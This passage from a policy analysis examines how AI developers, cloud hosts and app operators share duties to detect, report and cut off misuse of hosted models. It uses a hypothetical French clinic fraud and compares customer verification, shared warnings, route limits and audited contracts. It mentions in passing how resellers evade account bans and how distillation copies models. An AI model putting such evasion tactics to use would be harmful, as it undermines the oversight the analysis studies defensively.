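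A provider can try to solve the problem by having the customer instruct it to do the monitoring. This may be why AWS's June 2026 terms treated consent to data sharing as an instruction from the customer. It is debatable whether a customer that must consent in order to use the model is really giving an instruction. Schemes that leave the text in the customer's storage are easier to defend, since the customer decides who reads it.

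The GDPR requires a company to keep no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than it needs, so a provider should be able to explain why it stores data for 30 days. The law doesn't set a maximum storage period. It doesn't ban monitoring either, and some monitoring helps companies keep personal data secure, which the GDPR also requires.

Some professions have stricter rules. An American hospital can share patients' records with a cloud provider only under a contract that limits what the provider does with them. European banks must manage the risks from their technology suppliers under a law called DORA, and they remain responsible for work they outsource. Lawyers risk losing legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with clients from disclosure in court. An opponent could argue that a lawyer gave up that protection by letting a cloud provider's staff read the text.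 The argument is weaker if only software has scanned it, but the rules vary by country.

### A French clinic

Suppose a clinic in Lyon uses an app that drafts letters to patients from their medical notes. A German firm built the app on an American developer's model, which runs on a third company's servers. The model has systemic risk under the AI Act. A receptionist uses the app to write to 40 patients, mentioning their real treatments and asking them to pay invented debts into his own account.

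The host's classifiers would probably miss this, because the app's intended uses include letters about unpaid bills. The clinic is likely to hear about it first, when a patient calls to dispute a debt. The table shows each company's position in December 2026, assuming the German firm and the host act as processors.

| Party | Role in the AI Act | What it can find out | What it must report | Whom it can cut off |
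|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Deployer | The receptionist's name and the patients affected | The data breach, to the French regulator and perhaps the patients | The receptionist |
| German firm | Provider of the AI system | The log-in and any text it saved | A data breach it discovers, to the clinic | The log-in or the clinic |
| Host | Unsettled | The German firm's account and any text it stored | A data breach it discovers, to the German firm | The German firm, and with it every other clinic |
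| American developer | Provider of the model | Perhaps only the volume of use | A serious incident, to the AI Office, if this counts as one | Nobody, unless the host agrees |

Privacy law imposes the clearest duty. The receptionist's use of the records would probably count as a personal data breach, and the clinic would normally have 72 hours after learning of it to notify the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The clinic would also have to tell the patients if the risk to them was high. Breaching medical secrecy is also a crime in France, so the clinic has reason to be careful about what it shows the German firm, the host or the developer while it investigates.

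The AI Act adds little. An app that drafts letters is probably not high-risk, so the clinic wouldn't have to report the fraud to the German firm even if the postponed rules were already in force. The developer has to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This arguably covers misuse of medical records, but it is unsettled whether a fraud by one employee qualifies, and the developer may never learn of the fraud. Contracts may require more, for instance that the German firm answer the host's questions.

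If the clinic began using the app to decide which emergency patients to see first, it could become the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027, because the Act treats emergency triage as high-risk and the clinic would have changed the app's purpose. Few clinics could carry out a provider's duties alone. The German firm would have to help unless its terms had ruled out such a use. If the app also counted as a medical device, these duties might not apply until August 2028. For devices that already have their own incident rules, the draft guidance described by Taylor Wessing would require reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights.

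A third kind of misuse, such as the receptionist asking the app how to grow a dangerous pathogen, would concern the developer much more. The developer's duty to reduce systemic risk would clearly apply, and a classifier would be more likely to notice the request. But the host would have the flagged text, the German firm would know which log-in it came from, and the AI Act doesn't clearly require either of them to tell the developer.

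## Which measures would close the gaps, and what would they cost?

The AI Act doesn't clearly require hosts and operators to warn a model's developer about misuse, but companies could close part of this gap themselves. They could check customers' identities at every step, share warnings, keep the riskiest functions off poorly monitored routes, and sign contracts that outsiders can audit. Each measure costs money, and people who have done nothing wrong would bear some of the cost.

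### Checking customers at each step

Banks must find out who their customers are and who owns them, a duty known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for clouds that rent out enough chips to train the most capable models. The cloud would check a customer's details against government registries and identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would also report high-risk customers to the government.

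The proposal doesn't cover the computing power used to run finished models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also leaves out services that sell ready-made models, though it notes that the same checks could help there. A company that trains a large model spends tens of millions of dollars and usually negotiates with a sales team, which gives the cloud provider time to check it, but a reseller of Claude can spread its use over thousands of small accounts.

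For hosted models, each seller would have to check its own business customers. AWS would check an aggregator, and the aggregator would check the apps it serves. Each could keep its customers' documents and pass on only the result of the check. These checks would help mainly against unauthorised resale and hidden ownership.

Developers' checks in 2026 were narrower. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its updated policy, due to take effect on 8 July, would apply ID and selfie checks to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. In June, Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reported that OpenAI required organisations using its API to verify with an ID, and that each ID could verify only one organisation in 90 days. That limit makes it harder to open accounts in bulk,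 but checking one person's ID doesn't show who owns the company.

Proper ownership checks could make resale much more expensive. In the earlier example, replacing Alibaba's banned accounts at $30 each cost a third of a cent per exchange. If each account required a shell company and a willing director, at an assumed $1,000 per account, the cost would rise to about 12 cents per exchange. Few resellers could pay this and still undercut Anthropic, but a company of Alibaba's size could afford it for a while.

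People would probably evade checks on AI customers in the ways they have evaded banking rules. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, and others hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. Cloud and app companies would pay for the AI checks at first, then probably raise their prices.

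Privacy is a serious objection, because every company that collects passports becomes a target for thieves. Geudens cites the theft in November 2026 of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a single service provider's server (*How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*). Anthropic leaves the ID images with an outside company, Persona, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026), but this only shifts the risk of theft to Persona. It would be safer to check businesses, and to check their individual users only when those users want a high-risk function.

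Checks can also exclude people. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but not digital or temporary paper ones, according to its *Identity verification on Claude* (June 2026 copy). A start-up in a country with a poor company registry may struggle to prove who owns it. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring no documents for modest use of less capable models. The usage limit would have to apply to the combined use of linked accounts, or resellers would split their use between accounts to stay below it.

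### Sharing warnings without sharing prompts

A reseller banned by Anthropic can move to Bedrock or Google, and an attacker who splits suspicious requests between two clouds may escape notice on both. To combine what they know about a customer, the clouds need to match identifiers such as payment cards or network addresses, but they don't need to share prompts.

The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three main clouds, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only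 for safety and security. The agreement concentrates on large-scale risks, so it probably doesn't cover a fraud like the one at the French clinic.

There is little public evidence of results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks and improved their security as a result, but it doesn't give the number of accounts they closed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) called the details of the agreement's use unclear.

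In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of distillation through the forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic and Google declined to comment. The sharing didn't prevent Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, though it may have helped Anthropic find them.

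Competition law makes the forum's members cautious because they are rivals. American regulators have said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as Egan and Heim note. But in December 2024 the regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral). The forum's director testified that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export-control law (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill intended to protect legitimate cooperation on security.

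The issue became more contentious when AI companies sought antitrust protection for much broader cooperation. Dario Amodei wanted a narrow waiver to let developers coordinate on safety, but lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies feared it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for an exemption that would let companies slow development together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

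These objections are much weaker against a warning about a fraudulent payment card. An agreement to slow development limits what customers can buy, while a warning leaves each company free to decide what to do. The danger would return if members agreed to ban everyone on a shared list, because six companies could then shut a customer or a small competitor out of most of the market. Each company should therefore review any match separately and offer a right of appeal.

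Two companies can also use a technique called private set intersection to find the entries that appear on both their lists without disclosing the rest to each other. It normally finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reseller with a new card. In Europe, network addresses and card details are often personal data, so companies would need a legal basis for comparing them.

Sharing warnings is probably the cheapest of the four measures, since members pay mainly for staff and software. But smaller hosts and aggregators outside the forum may receive no warnings, and banned customers could move to them. As of February, the forum planned to try sharing warnings with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models.

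### Keeping risky functions on suitable routes

A developer could set conditions that a route must meet before it carries a high-risk function. Someone would have to monitor traffic across requests, though the customer could hold the records if necessary. The host would have to install new classifiers promptly and withdraw the function within an agreed time. If a cloud provider refused, its customers could still buy the function on a service the developer runs, such as Claude Platform on AWS.

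Companies already limit access to some hosted models. In November 2026, the version of Claude hosted on Azure did not include Fable or Mythos, and Bedrock refused requests from customers who did not permit the storage a model required. Limits can also apply to functions instead of whole models, as when Anthropic sold Fable 5 widely and restricted Mythos 5.

Hosted models suit this approach better than rented chips. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud renting out chips could easily close an account, but could not withdraw a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and knows which one it is, so it could disable Fable for everyone in June.

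There is some encouraging evidence that such limits work, but not much. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos by September, but its own contractors had got into Mythos Preview. A developer's own routes and its vendors' access therefore need to meet the same conditions as access through a cloud.

Under this measure, the developer loses sales, and customers that must keep their data with AWS lose the function. Anthropic earns so much through the clouds that it would be under pressure to relax its conditions, as it did with the 30-day storage rule.

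Small organisations could lose the most. Meserole warns that AI makes it easier to attack water, energy, healthcare and local government operators with weak defences. These operators have good reason to want the same abilities for defence, but a small water company may not qualify for a programme like Project Glasswing or have the staff to monitor its use of the model. A security firm or public agency could scan the company's software through an approved route and send it the results. The company would get much of the benefit without direct access, but it would depend on someone else to choose what to scan.

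Restricted access also gives the developer power over competition. aicentral cites an argument that Glasswing's exclusive access to Mythos Preview could break the US law against agreements that restrain trade, and that AI firms have overstated risks to justify such restrictions. Published admission rules and an independent appeal would make it harder for the developer to favour partners over competitors, but it would still have an advantage from its own use of the model.

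A restriction may also drive customers to models whose weights anyone can download. Huxiu quotes a ChatGPT user who reacted to identity checks by suggesting a switch to a local model. Distillation worsens the problem because, as Meserole explains, it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Developers should therefore restrict only functions in which their model clearly outperforms the best downloadable models, and repeat the comparison regularly. Once downloadable models match it, the restriction burdens lawful customers and gives the public little protection.

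### Contracts that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't see most of the terms of contracts between developers and cloud providers. A stronger contract would set a deadline for reporting misuse, require regular shutdown tests and let an independent auditor check both.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a company forced to report before it has finished investigating may produce an unreliable report. A contract could avoid this by setting two deadlines. For example, AWS might have 24 hours to tell Anthropic that it had found serious misuse and how it had responded, and two weeks to explain the cause. These reports would also give Anthropic the information it needs to report incidents under state laws. Companies could report minor problems and near misses through a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine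 safety-critical industries, considers this option.

The forum also expects companies with tested procedures to respond better than those that improvise. The June recall supports this, since Netlify was still discovering failed requests hours after Anthropic withdrew the models. In a drill, the companies could withdraw a model from test accounts on every route, including gateways, and measure how long requests kept working.

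A drill can't show whether a host would obey an unwelcome request. To reduce the risk of refusal, the contract could require the host to suspend access first and take any dispute to an arbitrator afterwards, with the developer paying for a mistaken suspension. That liability would protect innocent customers, but it would also make the developer more reluctant to act against a customer worth billions, where a mistake would cost the most.

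Outside auditors could see whether companies make exceptions for such customers. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers give employee-like access to evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Evaluators with that access might have noticed that the classifiers on Anthropic's feedback platforms were off. On Bedrock, however, AWS holds the records, so an auditor would need access from AWS too.

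Random checks would be a poor way to find favouritism. Suppose a cloud handled 1,000 cases of suspected misuse in a year and an auditor read 60 at random. If the cloud had mishandled 50 of the 1,000, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if its only bad decision was to ignore misuse by one huge customer, the chance of finding it would be 6%. An auditor should therefore read every decision about the largest customers.

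Auditors could do much of their work by opening test accounts, imitating misuse and timing the host's response. They would need to read customers' real text, which lawful customers may object to, only to judge disputed cases. Developers and clouds would pay for the audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Small hosts could struggle to afford the audits, but scaling the checks to each host's size and the models it offers would help.

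Penalties also matter. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined one bank $500,000 and reporting rose sharply, according to Egan and Heim. Amazon could likewise ignore a contract that Anthropic is afraid to enforce, unless the auditor also reports to a regulator.

### The measures against five kinds of failure

| Failure | Customer verification | Shared warnings | Limits on routes | Audited contracts |
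|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Little help, because the real customer passes | Help if the thief uses several hosts | Reduce what a stolen key can reach | Speed up warnings and cut-offs |
| Unauthorised resale | Raises the cost of new accounts | Help hosts find linked accounts | Keep the riskiest functions off ordinary accounts | Can require hosts to act on warnings |
| App misuse | Identifies the operator, but rarely the user | Little help unless apps can identify repeat offenders | Keep risky functions out of poorly monitored apps | Can set operators a deadline to investigate |
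| Vendor leaks | Helps if it covers vendors' staff | Little help until somebody finds the leak | Help if vendors must meet the same conditions | Let outsiders test vendors' access |
| A large customer's refusal | No help, because its identity is known | Little help | Let the developer withhold new functions, at a cost in sales | Expose special treatment, but the customer can still leave |
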